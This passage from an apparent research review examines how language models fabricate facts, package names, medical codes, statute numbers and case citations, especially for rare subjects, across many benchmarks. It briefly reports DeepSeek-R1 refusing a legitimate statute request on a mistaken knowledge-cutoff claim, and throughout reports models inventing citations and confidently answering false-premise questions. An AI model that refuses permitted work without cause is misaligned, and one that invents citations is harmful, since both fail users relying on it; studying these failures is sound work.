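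### Has scale flattened the curve or moved it?

In the early studies, increasing model size improved accuracy most on popular subjects. On the 4,000 least popular PopQA questions, models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters scored 15% and 16%, and the much larger GPT-3 scored 19%. The correlation between popularity and correct answers rose with model size, from roughly 0.1 for one of the smallest models to 0.4 for GPT-3.

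Kandpal and colleagues were more positive about the value of scale for rare facts. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, BLOOM's accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of its parameter count. But they estimated from this trend that a model would need more than 10<sup>18</sup> parameters to match people who had the relevant text in front of them. Their introduction gives a figure a thousand times smaller. The estimate assumes that only size changes, and developers have since changed the training text and methods too, so it is a poor forecast for current models.

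In the 2026 results, fabrication appears to rise less as subjects get rarer, but a test on a fixed range of subjects can't easily distinguish a smaller rise from one that has shifted to rarer subjects. Suppose one model is reliable on subjects with more than 10,000 page views a month, and its successor on those with more than 1,000. A test of subjects with 1,000 to 100,000 views would show the gap between rarer and more common subjects disappearing, even though the successor would still fail on subjects with fewer than 1,000.

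This affects how to interpret GPT-5.4's nearly constant precision. Every subject in that comparison had a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and at least ten statements in Wikidata. The rarest people in the biography study had fewer than 100 page views and fewer than 100 mentions in Wikipedia. A subject in the least popular group of the 2026 comparison could therefore be much better documented than one in the rarest group of the 2023 study. The large gains in accuracy and the remaining gaps are easier to explain if newer models mostly show the same decline in accuracy, but starting at rarer subjects. To confirm this, researchers would have to test old and new models on the same subjects, including some with almost no written record.

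Errors about rare subjects also seem to differ in kind from errors about common ones. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined confident mistakes by two small models, Mistral-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Qwen, and checked where each model had ranked the true answer among its possible next tokens. For common facts, the true answer typically ranked fifth or sixth. For rare facts, its median rank was 16 in Qwen and 42 in Mistral. The models had some knowledge of the common facts but chose the wrong answer, while they often had very little knowledge of the rare facts.

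*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates errors that draw on real associations with the subject from errors that do not. Placing a politician's birth in the city where the politician later became mayor would be an error of the first kind. From the least to the most popular of three groups of subjects, correct answers rose from 5% to 52% and errors with no link to the subject fell from 94% to 34%, but errors based on real associations rose from 1% to 14%. Someone who asks mostly about famous subjects will therefore see more errors based on real associations, which are probably harder to notice because they fit what the person already knows.

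### Subjects that do not exist

An invented subject is the most extreme case of rarity, since the training text contains nothing about it. It also makes fabrication easier to measure, because if a disease does not exist, any discovery date a model gives for it must be false.

Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, created 62,411 made-up subjects by recombining parts of real names, including terms such as "myelopathy carcinomas" and events such as the "Delta Air train crash". They kept only names with no exact match in a collection of 3.4 billion documents. They then asked models whether each subject existed, what it meant, and when and where it originated, and counted any reply that did not abstain as a hallucination.

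The wording of the question made a large difference. Six small open models wrongly treated the subject as real in 16% of replies when asked whether it existed, but in 33% when asked what it meant. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the newest models in the study, the rates on invented technical terms were 6% and 42%. A model can apparently identify a term as doubtful when asked whether it exists, and still define it when the question implies that it does.

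Larger models did not always fabricate less. When asked what invented terms meant, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters answered 26% of the time, and Llama 3.3 with 70 billion answered 51% of the time. In the Qwen 3 family, the rate fell as size increased to 14 billion parameters, then rose again at 32 billion. Larger models may have learned more about the separate words in an invented term, which would make it easier for them to write a plausible definition.

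To test whether these results apply to real but rare subjects, Jung and Gonen compared how often models abstained on invented concepts, real concepts with at most 15 matches in the same collection, and common concepts with at least 500. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and kind of subject, abstention on invented concepts had a correlation of 0.78 with abstention on rare ones, but only 0.31 with common ones. Models also declined in similar ways for invented and rare concepts, for example by expressing uncertainty. With common concepts, they more often accepted that the concept existed but said the question did not apply to it.

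This is good evidence that models have trouble telling a rare subject from an invented one. It is weaker evidence about fabrication, because the correlation concerns only whether the model answered, and an answer about a rare concept can be true, unlike an answer about an invented one. Abstaining doesn't guarantee accuracy either, since 11 of the 64 abstaining replies that the researchers read closely contained a false claim about something related.

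Giordano and Razniewski included a smaller test of this kind, with 100 invented subjects and an explicit instruction to return nothing for an unknown one. GPT-5.4 invented facts for 22 of the subjects, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. Although Llama 4 Scout fabricated most often, DeepSeek V3.2 produced more statements, with 1,944 in total, or about 45 for each subject it accepted, compared with about seven per subject for Llama 4 Scout.

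#### Software packages

Programmers build on packages, which are ready-made code that they download by name from public registries. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that no one could fulfil. Some asked for something mathematically impossible, while others asked for help with a package that does not exist. For one such package, "dotenv-vault-lite", 16 of the 17 models wrote code or instructions. This is a security risk because an attacker can register the made-up name and wait for someone to install the package.

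Larger models were much better at recognising mathematical and other theoretical impossibilities, with the hallucination rate falling from 84% among the smallest models to 32% among those with at least 80 billion parameters. On nonexistent JavaScript and Rust packages, the rate fell only from 100% to 85%. The 85% is based on 22 requests to each of five models, and their results varied widely. DeepSeek-V3.2 and gpt-oss 120B failed on all 22 requests, while MiniMax-M3 failed on half.

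In the same large models, the rate was below 85% for two other programming languages, at 50% for invented Python modules and 15% for invented parts of Java. One plausible reason is that the languages differ in how many obscure real names they have. The main JavaScript registry holds millions of packages, most of which a model has barely encountered, so an unfamiliar name there is weaker evidence that something does not exist than an unfamiliar name in a well-documented standard library. If this is right, the risk depends partly on how many real but obscure names exist alongside the false one.

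Familiarity with a real name seems to help models reject a false one that resembles it. Across all 17 models, a misspelled version of a real package name led to a hallucination 14% of the time, compared with 94% for a well-formed but fictional JavaScript package. A model that has often seen the correct spelling can recognise the mistake, but nothing in its training contradicts an invented name.

These rates are for trick questions, in which the user supplies the false name, and they are far higher than the rate at which models bring up nonexistent packages themselves. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) counted the packages that five models mentioned across about 40,000 responses each and found that 3.6% to 5.0% did not exist, depending on the model. The lowest rate, from Claude Haiku 4.5, was almost the same as that of the best model in an earlier study of 2024 models. Dasu and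 colleagues also counted a reply as a hallucination if it warned that the package might not exist but wrote the code anyway. Such replies made up 19% of their hallucinations across all types of request.

### Medical codes as a counterexample

Medical coding is a good test of whether rarity always increases fabrication, because fabricated codes are unusually easy to count. SNOMED CT, a clinical vocabulary, gives each concept, such as a disease or a blood test, its own number, and anyone can check whether a number exists.

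*Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies* (Born, Kambhatla and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 on hospital discharge summaries. In one version of the task, the relevant phrases were already marked and the models had to give the code for each. Between 14% and 19% of the codes they gave did not exist in the current US edition. The models invented codes only very slightly more often for rarer concepts, with a correlation of −0.04 between a concept's frequency and its hallucination rate. How often the exact phrase appeared made no detectable difference.

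The researchers work for a company that sells a competing system, and they used the company's software to revise the correct answers and estimate the frequencies. This could affect the accuracy scores and the correlation, but it has less effect on the count of invented codes, which depends on the published vocabulary.

The measure of frequency probably explains much of this result. The researchers counted concepts in 100,000 discharge summaries, which measures how often doctors write about a concept, not how often its code appears in a model's training text. The phrases with the most invented codes were mainly abbreviations for routine blood measurements, such as MCV (the average volume of a red blood cell). These terms are among the most familiar in a hospital, but people who write about them seldom include the SNOMED code. When GPT-5.2 failed on such terms, it sometimes gave a correct code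 from LOINC, a different vocabulary.

Kandpal and colleagues had found a similar problem with trivia questions. When fewer than five documents mentioned both the subject and the answer, the number of documents mentioning the subject no longer predicted accuracy. In medical coding, the relevant number would be how many documents contain both the concept and its code. That number could be low for nearly every concept, common or rare, so there would be little variation with which to detect a correlation.

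The codes also differ from most trivia answers because their digits don't describe the thing they identify. A model that knows something about an obscure film can narrow down its country or decade, but knowing what the blood test MCV means doesn't help it work out the test's code. The last digit is a check digit, calculated from the others to catch typing errors, and it was wrong in more than 99% of the malformed codes in most versions of the task. The models had learned roughly what a code looks like, but not the codes or the rule for the last digit.

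The correlation also doesn't cover real codes given for the wrong concept. With the phrases marked, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the correct code 45% of the time and a nonexistent one 14% of the time, so about 41% of its codes were real but wrong. If a model gives a rare concept the code of a broader, better-known one, rarity will lower its accuracy without increasing the number of invented codes.

Finally, the correlation may understate the relationship, because two problems tend to push it towards zero. An ordinary correlation measures how well a straight line fits, and word and concept frequencies are so uneven that a few very common items can dominate the result unless researchers use a logarithmic scale. Half of the concepts in the annotated summaries appeared at most twice, so their individual hallucination rates are very imprecise.

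The same study found a slightly stronger link with specificity. Codes further down the vocabulary's hierarchy, which stand for narrower concepts, led to more hallucinations, with a correlation of 0.09. The correlation is still small, but its direction fits the explanation that the published text models learn from includes codes for general concepts more often than codes for narrow ones. Researchers could test this by counting how often each code appears beside its concept in a public training dataset.

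## Can models cite a law down to the article and paragraph?

Statutes are a good test of specificity because legal citations have nested levels, such as article and paragraph. The official text shows whether an article exists, how many paragraphs it has and what they say. Benchmarks for Chinese, Thai, German and Saudi law each test some of these levels. Their results suggest that errors become more common with each added level, while outright fabrication depends more on whether the model has to supply a number or a string of words.

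### Finding the right article and paragraph

CLaw, a test on Chinese statutes that Xu and colleagues published in September 2025, splits 306 national laws into 64,849 entries, down to the numbered items inside a paragraph. It includes older versions of laws that have since changed. One of its two tasks gives the model the text of a provision, with the law's name and date, and asks for the article, paragraph and subparagraph numbers. Because the law is named, the model only has to work out where the passage is in it.

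The best of the ten models, Doubao-1.5-Pro, gave the right article for 58.8% of entries, followed by DeepSeek-V3 at 56.1% and DeepSeek-R1 at 55.8%. Qwen2.5-Max came fourth with 24.1%, and the six American models scored lower still. Average article accuracy across the ten models was therefore at most 34%. Average paragraph accuracy was about a third of that, so on average the models gave both numbers correctly for no more than about 11% of entries.

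The scoring guarantees some of this decline, because a paragraph counts as correct only if the article is also correct. But even when models found the right article, they gave the right paragraph only about a third of the time, which is no better than guessing if a typical article has three paragraphs.

This figure is harder to interpret because it includes articles that have no separate paragraphs. The answer key leaves the paragraph field empty for these articles and the prompt lets models write "None", so a model that has found the article can easily get this field right. If 20 of every 100 entries with the right article had no paragraph number, and models always left the field empty for them, those 20 would make up most of the 33 correct answers. Models would then have been correct on only 13 of the 80 entries that do have a paragraph number, or about one in six.

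The scoring could also exaggerate the decline. A model might write "paragraph 1" for an article that has only one, and Xu and colleagues do not state whether they counted this as correct. If they didn't, some of the decline reflects a difference in format rather than a lack of knowledge. Rescoring only the answers about articles with at least two paragraphs would show whether this happened.

Knowing the article and knowing the paragraph also seem to be partly separate abilities. DeepSeek-R1 was three percentage points behind Doubao on articles but almost five points ahead on paragraphs.

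None of these figures is a fabrication rate, because Xu and colleagues did not count how many of the wrong numbers referred to nonexistent provisions. They also scored refusals as wrong, which lowered o1's result in particular.

### Invented laws and invented sections

*NitiBench+*, from November 2026, covers newer models and counts invented citations separately. Each model receives the facts of a dispute that a Thai court has decided, the date of the decision and one or more legal questions. It must answer them and cite the supporting sections of law. A program then looks up each citation in a collection of 106,041 sections from 5,912 laws and counts it as invented if the law is not in the collection or has no section with that number.

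The table shows how 10 of the 33 models performed when answering 500 cases from memory. The score is for the whole answer, which three AI graders marked on the scale used for Thai bar examinations.

| Model | Cited sections that do not exist | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0 of 6,157 | 7.40 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1 of 4,940 | 7.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.2% | 6.25 |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX Legal | 11.1% | 2.91 |
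| GLM 5.3 Flash | 14.9% | 3.08 |
| OpenThaiGPT 8B | 23.8% | 0.95 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | 24.4% | 1.66 |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B | 37.6% | 1.73 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 44.3% | 1.15 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni 30B | 53.0% | 1.23 |

The best models avoided inventing sections without citing fewer of them. Fable 5.1 cited about 12 per case, and all were real. Models that knew less Thai law generally invented more, but knowledge doesn't explain all the variation. OpenThaiGPT had the lowest score of all 33 models, yet it invented sections less than half as often as Nemotron 3 Nano Omni.

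Of the 19,815 invented citations, 82% named a law that does not exist, and 18% named a real law with a nonexistent section. If each added detail simply made fabrication more likely, we would expect most of them to name a real law and invent the section.

Two models, Nemotron 3 Nano and Nemotron 3 Nano Omni, produced most of the invented laws. They answered each question three times, while most of the larger models answered once, which probably gives them extra weight in the total. The split may therefore reflect a few weak models more than models in general.

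Models invented sections less often than they invented laws, even after accounting for the order of the checks. The law was checked first, so a citation to an invented law never reached the section check, and the fair comparison for sections is with citations to real laws only. The two Fable models and three Gemini 4 models alone supplied about 23,000 real citations. With at least that many in the total, the rate of invented sections among citations to real laws is at most 36% of the rate of invented laws among all citations.

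A likely explanation is that laws have names and sections have numbers. A model that picked an article of China's Civil Code at random from 1 to 1,300 would almost always be wrong, but with 1,260 real articles it would name a nonexistent one only 3% of the time. A plausible law title that a model puts together from common legal words is much less likely to match a real one. (Some of the invented titles may be garbled versions of real titles, which would make them closer to ordinary errors.)

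The Thai results don't directly test specificity, however, because every model had to supply both the law and the section, and none was asked for the law alone.

### Real sections cited for the wrong rule

Every citation from Fable 5.1 would pass a check that the section exists, but a real section may not support the claim. To measure this, *NitiBench+* compares the model's citations with the sections the court relied on. Precision is the share of the model's citations that the court also used, and recall is the share of the court's sections that the model cited. The F1 score combines the two, so a model with 60% on both would score 0.60. Models from the large commercial developers scored between 0.26 and 0.60 when answering from memory.

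Even the best models therefore often cited different law from the court. Not all of these differences are mistakes, because a section the court did not need can still be relevant. In a version of the test with search, some answers cited every section the court did, plus an even larger number of others. These answers scored above their model's average, and 78% of the extra sections came from the same act as one of the court's. The F1 score therefore probably overstates how often models cite the wrong rule.

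A model can also cite the right section but use the wrong version of its text. In a 2014 Thai case, a woman claimed a lump sum from the social security fund after her sister died. At the time, the heirs listed in section 77 quater of the Social Security Act did not include sisters, who were added by a 2015 amendment. A model that uses only the current text would cite the correct section but reach the wrong result.

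This problem is common, since half of the 156,650 Thai decisions the researchers examined cite law that has since changed. They measured its effect by giving 13 models either the old or the current text of the relevant sections. When an amendment had changed the rule at issue, the current text lowered the score for the whole answer by 0.45 points out of 10. The F1 score for citations fell by only 0.04, because the models mostly cited the same section numbers with either text.

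#### The effect of search

When the models could search the law in force at the time of each decision, invented citations almost disappeared among those that used the search tool. All 13 proprietary models were at or near zero. Invented citations remained common among small models that rarely or never searched. Qwen3-8B never used the tool, and 19.2% of its citations were invented. OpenThai 2.0 Legal didn't use it either, and 19.4% of its citations were invented. The model it was built from made about three searches per case, so further training on Thai legal text seems to have stopped it from searching.

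Search did less to help models choose the right sections. The proprietary models' F1 scores ranged from 0.46 to 0.66 with search, and from 0.86 to 0.92 when they received the court's sections directly. Fable 5.1's score for the whole answer rose from 7.40 without search to 7.78 with it and 8.04 with the court's sections.

A model using web search can also return real text under the wrong article number. Xu and colleagues asked Doubao, with web search on, for Article 11 of China's Administrative Litigation Law as it stood in June 2017. The model returned a provision that had been Article 11 in 1989 but had since become Article 12.

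### Reciting the text

The other task in CLaw gives the model a provision's number and asks for its exact words. Here a model has many more ways to produce something that matches no law. DeepSeek-R1's mistakes included:

- **A small change:** it replaced "procedures, time limits" with "specific measures" in a rule from the patent law.
- **The wrong paragraph:** when asked for the third paragraph of an article, it recited the fourth.
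- **Mixed provisions:** it recited an article of the advertising law correctly, then added penalties from another article as if they were part of the first.
- **An invented provision:** Article 48 of the 2012 exit and entry law lets foreigners with permanent residence live and work in China. R1 instead wrote a rule about people stranded by natural disasters or equipment failure.

R1 also refused some requests without good reason. For example, it refused to recite a law from April 2024, citing a knowledge cutoff of July 2024, even though the law came before that date. Xu and colleagues do not report how common each kind of mistake was.

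Their scores show that models can know what a provision is about without knowing its wording. On a measure of exact phrase overlap that runs from 0 to 1, Doubao scored 0.45 and GPT-4o only 0.02. The gap was much smaller on a measure of similarity in meaning, where Doubao scored 0.81 and GPT-4o 0.59. Doubao was much better than R1 at reciting provisions, though R1 was better at identifying their paragraphs.

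#### How overlap scores work

GPBam, the German benchmark from Zubaer and colleagues, also asks models to recite provisions from memory. It scores them by finding the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both texts, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has L words, the official text has m words and the answer has n words, the score out of 100 is:

100 × 2L ÷ (m + n)

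Suppose a law reads "The losing party shall bear the costs of the proceedings", which is ten words. An answer that inserts "not" after "shall" reverses the rule, but it has eleven words and contains all ten of the original in order, so it scores 200 × 10 ÷ 21, or about 95. The answer "Whoever loses the case pays the costs" is a fair paraphrase, but it scores about 35 because it shares only three words in order ("the", "the" and "costs").

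A low score therefore doesn't prove fabrication, and a high score doesn't guarantee that the law is right. The prompt tells models to give the most detailed summary they can if they can't reproduce the exact wording. A model that does this will score badly without inventing anything, unless it presents the summary as a quotation. The prompt also asks for no warnings, which makes it harder for a model to indicate whether it is quoting or summarizing.

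#### Are the most-cited provisions the best known?

Zubaer and colleagues tested 32 models on two sets of 100 provisions. One set contains the provisions that appear in the most German court decisions. The other contains those cited most often in the sample solutions to 81 practice exams in public law.

| Model | Most cited by courts | Most cited in exam solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.0 | 74.5 |
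| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.8 | 74.9 |
| Mistral Large | 50.5 | 56.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 39.1 | 50.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 36.1 | 23.1 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.4 | 21.7 |

Claude Opus 5's results look like a rarity effect, with better recall of the provisions that courts cite most. But 21 of the 32 models did better on the exam set. (Opus 5 was also the only model that the researchers ran through agent software, which adds its own instructions, although the records show that it could open nothing but the file containing the prompt.)

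These results are weak evidence for or against an effect of rarity, because both sets consist of heavily cited provisions. The researchers also did not match the sets for length, and longer provisions are harder to recite without a mistake.

Court citations may also be a poor measure of rarity, because they rarely repeat a provision's text. The court set comes mostly from the codes of civil and administrative procedure and the civil code. The exam set draws heavily on the German constitution, whose wording probably appears more often in textbooks, news and political debate. A better test would count how often each provision's wording appears in a public training dataset, and include some provisions that hardly anyone quotes.

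#### Citations in full legal opinions

The same models also wrote full legal opinions on the 81 exam cases. Models that recited the exam provisions better tended to write better opinions, with a rank correlation of 0.92. On average, 56% of the provisions they cited appeared in the model solution, but they cited only 16% of the provisions in it. A typical opinion cited 14 or 15 provisions, while the solution cited 52. Omitting relevant law was therefore a larger problem than citing law outside the solution.

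Seven of the models also wrote opinions after receiving the text of nearly all the provisions in the solution. Their scores rose by only 2 to 6 points out of 100, and none cited even half of the solution's provisions.

The scores may be too lenient about fabrication. Three smaller models graded the opinions, and Claude Opus 5 regraded 21 of them as a check. It agreed with the smaller models on the worst opinions but graded the better ones more harshly. Its comments suggest that the smaller models deducted too little for fabricated provisions and reversed conclusions, even though they had the correct solution.

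### A less documented law

*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (Alrajeh, 2026) offers a clearer comparison between a famous law and an obscure one. It tested three freely available models on the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Saudi Arabia's Personal Data Protection Law, which cover similar subjects, though far more has been written online about the GDPR. The benchmark has 60 questions about each law, in both Arabic and English, and models could always reply that they were unsure or that no such article exists.

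Some questions simply asked which article governs a subject, such as transfers of data abroad. The share of correct answers was:

| Model | GDPR | Saudi law |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 100% | 40% |
| Nemotron 3 Super 120B | 100% | 13% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 94% | 7% |

This gap apparently arose because the models had learned much less about the Saudi law itself. Guessing can't explain it, because a guess should be more likely to hit the right article in the Saudi law, which has 43 articles to the GDPR's 99. The language of the question can't explain it either, since asking in English gave no consistent advantage over asking in Arabic.

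Alrajeh reports that models "fabricated" between 60% and 77% of their answers to these questions about the Saudi law. The term is broader in that paper because it includes citations to real articles on the wrong subject, which seem to make up most of the wrong answers. Among wrong citations on Saudi questions that had an answer, 40% were within three articles of the right one. Random wrong citations would be that close at most 14% of the time, so the models seem to have learned roughly where some rules were.

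#### Questions about provisions that do not exist

The benchmark also has 18 trap questions for each law, where the correct answer is that the requested article does not exist. For example, a question might ask which article of the Saudi law gives people the right to move their data to another company. The GDPR has such a right, but the Saudi law does not. Models correctly rejected 89% of the GDPR traps but only 50% of the Saudi ones. They answered 48% of the Saudi traps with an article number.

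These answers are closer to fabrication than an ordinary wrong citation is, because the law doesn't contain the provision they describe. The article number is usually real, though, so checking that it exists would miss the problem. In all 15 answers where the models could have used the matching GDPR article's number, they instead gave one that looked plausible for the Saudi law, which makes the mistake harder to notice.

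Models failed most often on questions about deadlines that appear only in the Saudi law's implementing regulations. One asked which article of the law itself sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting a data breach. Six of nine answers to such questions named an article. Another question asked about Article 32, which has been repealed, and two of four answers described what it supposedly covers.

These samples are very small. Limits on free access meant that Alrajeh collected only 372 of 720 planned answers, including 55 from Gemini. The Saudi law is also newer and leaves more detail to separate regulations, so the amount written about each law may not explain the whole gap. The gap on direct questions is too large to dismiss for these reasons, but its size may differ in stronger models. Fable 5.1's record on Thai law shows that a model can learn the section numbers of a legal system with far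 less online coverage than the EU's.

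## How reliable are case citations, quotations and page references?

The articles of a statute run in numerical order, so a model can learn that order as well as the individual numbers. Case citations lack this order, because their numbers only record where a decision appears in print. "Brown v. Board of Education, 347 U.S. 483 (1954)" lists the parties' names, the volume (347), the reporter (the *U.S. Reports*, a series that contains only Supreme Court decisions), the page where the decision begins (483) and the year. Decisions of the federal appeals courts appear in the *Federal Reporter*, and those of the district courts, where most federal cases start, in the *Federal Supplement*.

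Lawyers often add a pinpoint citation, which gives the page that supports their claim. For example, UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites "Fletcher v. Experian, 168 F.4th 231, 233 (5th Cir. 2026)". The decision begins on page 231, and the relevant passage is on page 233.

A model can estimate a case's volume number from the date of the decision, since volumes come out in order, but nothing about the case predicts the page number. A made-up volume and page can also belong to a real case. According to the UNC Law Library, the legal databases Lexis and Westlaw have occasionally linked an invented case to the real case with the same citation.

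### The first large test

In the founding study of language models' accuracy on American case law, Dahl and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2, all available in 2023. They drew 5,000 cases from each of the three levels of federal court and wrote 14 kinds of question, from whether a case exists to what legal principle it established. They ran more than 800,000 queries in total.

The table shows how often two of the models gave false answers when the prompt contained no solved examples. Abstentions count as answers that are not false.

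| Question | GPT-4, Supreme Court | GPT-4, district courts | PaLM 2, Supreme Court | PaLM 2, district courts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does this case exist? | 20% | 17% | 5% | 2% |
| Which court decided it? | 0% | 83% | 0% | 84% |
| What is its citation? | 62% | 61% | 91% | 100% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 80% | 92% | 82% | 99% |
| Give any quotation from it | 31% | 0.1% | 99% | 99% |

Across all models and all questions with an answer key, false answers were least common for Supreme Court cases and most common for district court cases. Part of the gap is due to there being many more district courts to choose from. The sample also spreads Supreme Court cases evenly over more than two centuries, so it probably contains more obscure cases than lawyers usually look up.

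GPT-4 seems to be an exception, with no more false citations for district courts than for the Supreme Court and almost no false quotations. But the study's abstention rates show that GPT-4 knew far less about the lower courts and declined more often:

| GPT-4 was asked for | Correct | False | Abstained | False, share of attempted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citation, Supreme Court | 28% | 62% | 10% | 69% |
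| Citation, appeals courts | 2% | 73% | 25% | 97% |
| Citation, district courts | 0.4% | 61% | 39% | 99% |
| Quotation, Supreme Court | 0.2% | 31% | 69% | 99% |

When asked for citations, GPT-4 gave false answers to about the same share of all questions at the top and bottom of the court system. But the share of its attempted answers that were false rose from 69% at the top to 99% in the district courts. A lawyer who received a district court citation from GPT-4 could therefore assume it was wrong.

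Small changes to the prompt greatly affected whether models declined to answer. When the prompt began with three solved examples, GPT-4's refusals to give district court quotations fell from 99.9% to 26%, and nearly every quotation it then gave was false. GPT-3.5 went from declining every request for a lower-court quotation to inventing one every time. The examples showed that the user expected a quotation but gave no information about the case in question. With district court citations, however, the examples made GPT-4 decline more often.

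The quotation results are bad enough to raise doubts about the grading. With examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave almost no correct quotations, even though models could choose any passage from the majority opinion and 5,000 Supreme Court cases must include some of the most quoted opinions in American law. The matching program was supposed to tolerate small differences, but it may still have rejected some real quotations, and it would have marked a real passage from a dissent as false.

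### Does more detail explain the errors?

Dahl and colleagues sorted their questions into low, moderate and high complexity, and found that false answers became more common as complexity rose. Their scale mixes the amount of detail requested with the need for legal reasoning, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of specificity. The moderate group includes both quotations, which require exact words, and whether the court affirmed or reversed the decision below, which requires one of two words. The high group includes whether two cases agree.

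The rates also can't be compared directly, because some questions are much easier to guess. Random guesses between "affirm" and "reverse" would be wrong half the time. Three of the four models were wrong on 50% to 54% of Supreme Court cases, so their answers were apparently little more than guesses. GPT-4 had a higher error rate on citations, 62%, but it had learned some of them, since nobody could guess 28% of citations correctly.

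Five of the six high-complexity questions had no answer key, so the researchers asked each of them twice and checked whether the answers contradicted each other. This gives a minimum error rate, because a model can repeat the same mistake. GPT-4's two answers about the central holding (the legal rule a case established) contradicted each other in 60% of Supreme Court cases and 77% of district court cases.

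A model can do well on the existence question by always answering yes. GPT-3.5 wrongly denied fewer than 1% of real cases, but it also accepted 66% of invented cases attributed to the Supreme Court and 97% of those attributed to district courts. PaLM 2 accepted 17% and 71%, respectively.

GPT-4 accepted about 80% of the real Supreme Court cases and none of the invented ones. This is better than Dahl and colleagues suggest when they describe it as preferring to deny that any case exists. However, some of the invented cases may have been easy to spot because their names sound fictional, such as "SolarFlare Technologies v. Armstrong".

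The results for authors suggest that the amount of detail matters less than how often a detail appears beside the case name. GPT-4 gave the right citation for 28% of Supreme Court cases but the right author for only 20%, even though a citation requires an exact volume and page while only a small number of justices serve at any time. Writers who mention a case usually give its citation and often leave out who wrote the opinion. (In the appeals courts, the order was reversed, but GPT-4 was right less than 5% of the time on both.)

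### Famous and obscure cases

The study's best evidence on rarity comes from comparing Supreme Court cases with each other, which rules out differences between courts. False answers became less common as a case's centrality in the citation network rose, and for every model except Llama 2 they fell sharply above roughly the 90th percentile. These three models were therefore much more accurate on a small group of landmark decisions than on other cases, including many fairly prominent ones.

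The models also did best on cases from 1953 to 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest ones. People have had little time to write about new cases, and the models may have had little text from the years just before their training ended. These reasons fit very old cases less well, but lawyers probably rarely cite most of them.

When the models could not identify who wrote an opinion, they tended to name one of a few justices. Llama 2 named Justice Story far too often, and PaLM 2 tended to name Justice McLean. Both men sat on the Court in the nineteenth century and wrote opinions, so these wrong answers still name real justices.

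Questions with a false premise came closer to measuring fabrication. The researchers asked what a judge had argued in dissent in cases where that judge had not dissented. GPT-4 described the nonexistent dissent in 69% of Supreme Court cases and 84% of appeals court cases, and PaLM 2 did so almost every time. GPT-4 also gave an overruling year for 53% of cases that no court had overruled. Llama 2 rarely made either error, but often because it instead responded that a real case or judge did not exist.

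### Were the models less confident when they were wrong?

False citations would do less harm if models were visibly unsure of them. To estimate confidence, Dahl and colleagues asked each question ten more times with random variation switched on, and counted how often the new answers matched the original. They then calculated the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy:

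expected calibration error = E[|X − E[Y | X]|]

Here X is the confidence in an answer, and Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not. If a model repeats its answers 90% of the time but is right only half the time, the error is 0.40.

All four models were overconfident, with an overall calibration error of 0.057 for PaLM 2, 0.099 for GPT-3.5, 0.190 for GPT-4 and 0.421 for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the most accurate but ranked third in calibration, so its mistakes were more likely to mislead than those of PaLM 2 or GPT-3.5.

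A low calibration error doesn't mean that a model's answers are accurate. PaLM 2 got practically every district court citation wrong, yet its calibration error on them was only 0.002. This is probably because it almost never produced the same citation twice, so its measured confidence was as low as its accuracy. GPT-4's calibration error was 0.443 when it was asked who wrote Supreme Court opinions, because it kept repeating the same wrong names. Asking a question several times would therefore have exposed PaLM 2's invented citations much more reliably than GPT-4's wrong names.

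Dahl and colleagues also report worse calibration for lower courts. In their results for individual questions, this pattern appears mainly when the model had to name the court, which the citation gives away for Supreme Court cases. When asked for a case's citation without being shown solved examples, all four models had slightly smaller calibration error on district court cases than on Supreme Court cases, but nearly all of their district court citations were wrong.

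A later statistical correction reduced the overall error to 0.033 for GPT-4 and 0.035 for Llama 2. For Llama 2, it did so by lowering the confidence in every answer to 30% or less, so the confidence score barely distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

### Finding the cases that a court relied on

Lawyers need to find cases that support an argument more often than they need the citation for a case they can already name. *LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models on this harder task, using 1,000 American court opinions from the past decade. Each question describes a client's situation in about 60 to 100 words and asks for relevant precedents. The correct answers are the citations in the opinion on which the question is based. In a second version, the question supplies two to four of these citations and asks for the others.

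Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, scoring 6.8 out of 100 on the first version and 6.4 on the second. Size helped only a little. Llama 3.1 scored 1.5 with 8 billion parameters and 3.8 with 70 billion. SaulLM-54B, which was trained on legal text, also scored 3.8.

These are F1 scores, as in the Thai benchmark, and they can be very low even when a model invents nothing. Suppose a court cited 20 cases and a model lists eight real and relevant ones, two of which the court cited. Precision is 25% and recall is 10%, so the score is 14. Courts also cite cases on procedural points that a short description of the dispute may not mention. A limit of 400 tokens per answer restricted how many cases the models could list.

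#### What counts as a misleading answer

Chen and colleagues also report a "misleading answer rate". They take all the answers that scored 40 or below and calculate what share of these named at least one specific case or citation. The rate was above 94% for 20 of the 21 models and 89% for GPT-5 mini. (It also covers a third task, in which models had to identify the case behind an anonymous description.)

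This is not a fabrication rate, since the answer with eight real cases in the example above would count as misleading because it scored only 14. Reviewers sorted a sample of the citations missing from the answer key into four groups: nonexistent or impossible to verify, real but cited incorrectly, real but irrelevant, and real and possibly relevant. The paper does not report how many citations fell into each group, so it is unclear how much of the misleading material was invented.

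The rate shows that the models seldom declined. Their instructions encouraged this by telling them to act as legal research experts and list the relevant cases directly.

#### Telling models to abstain

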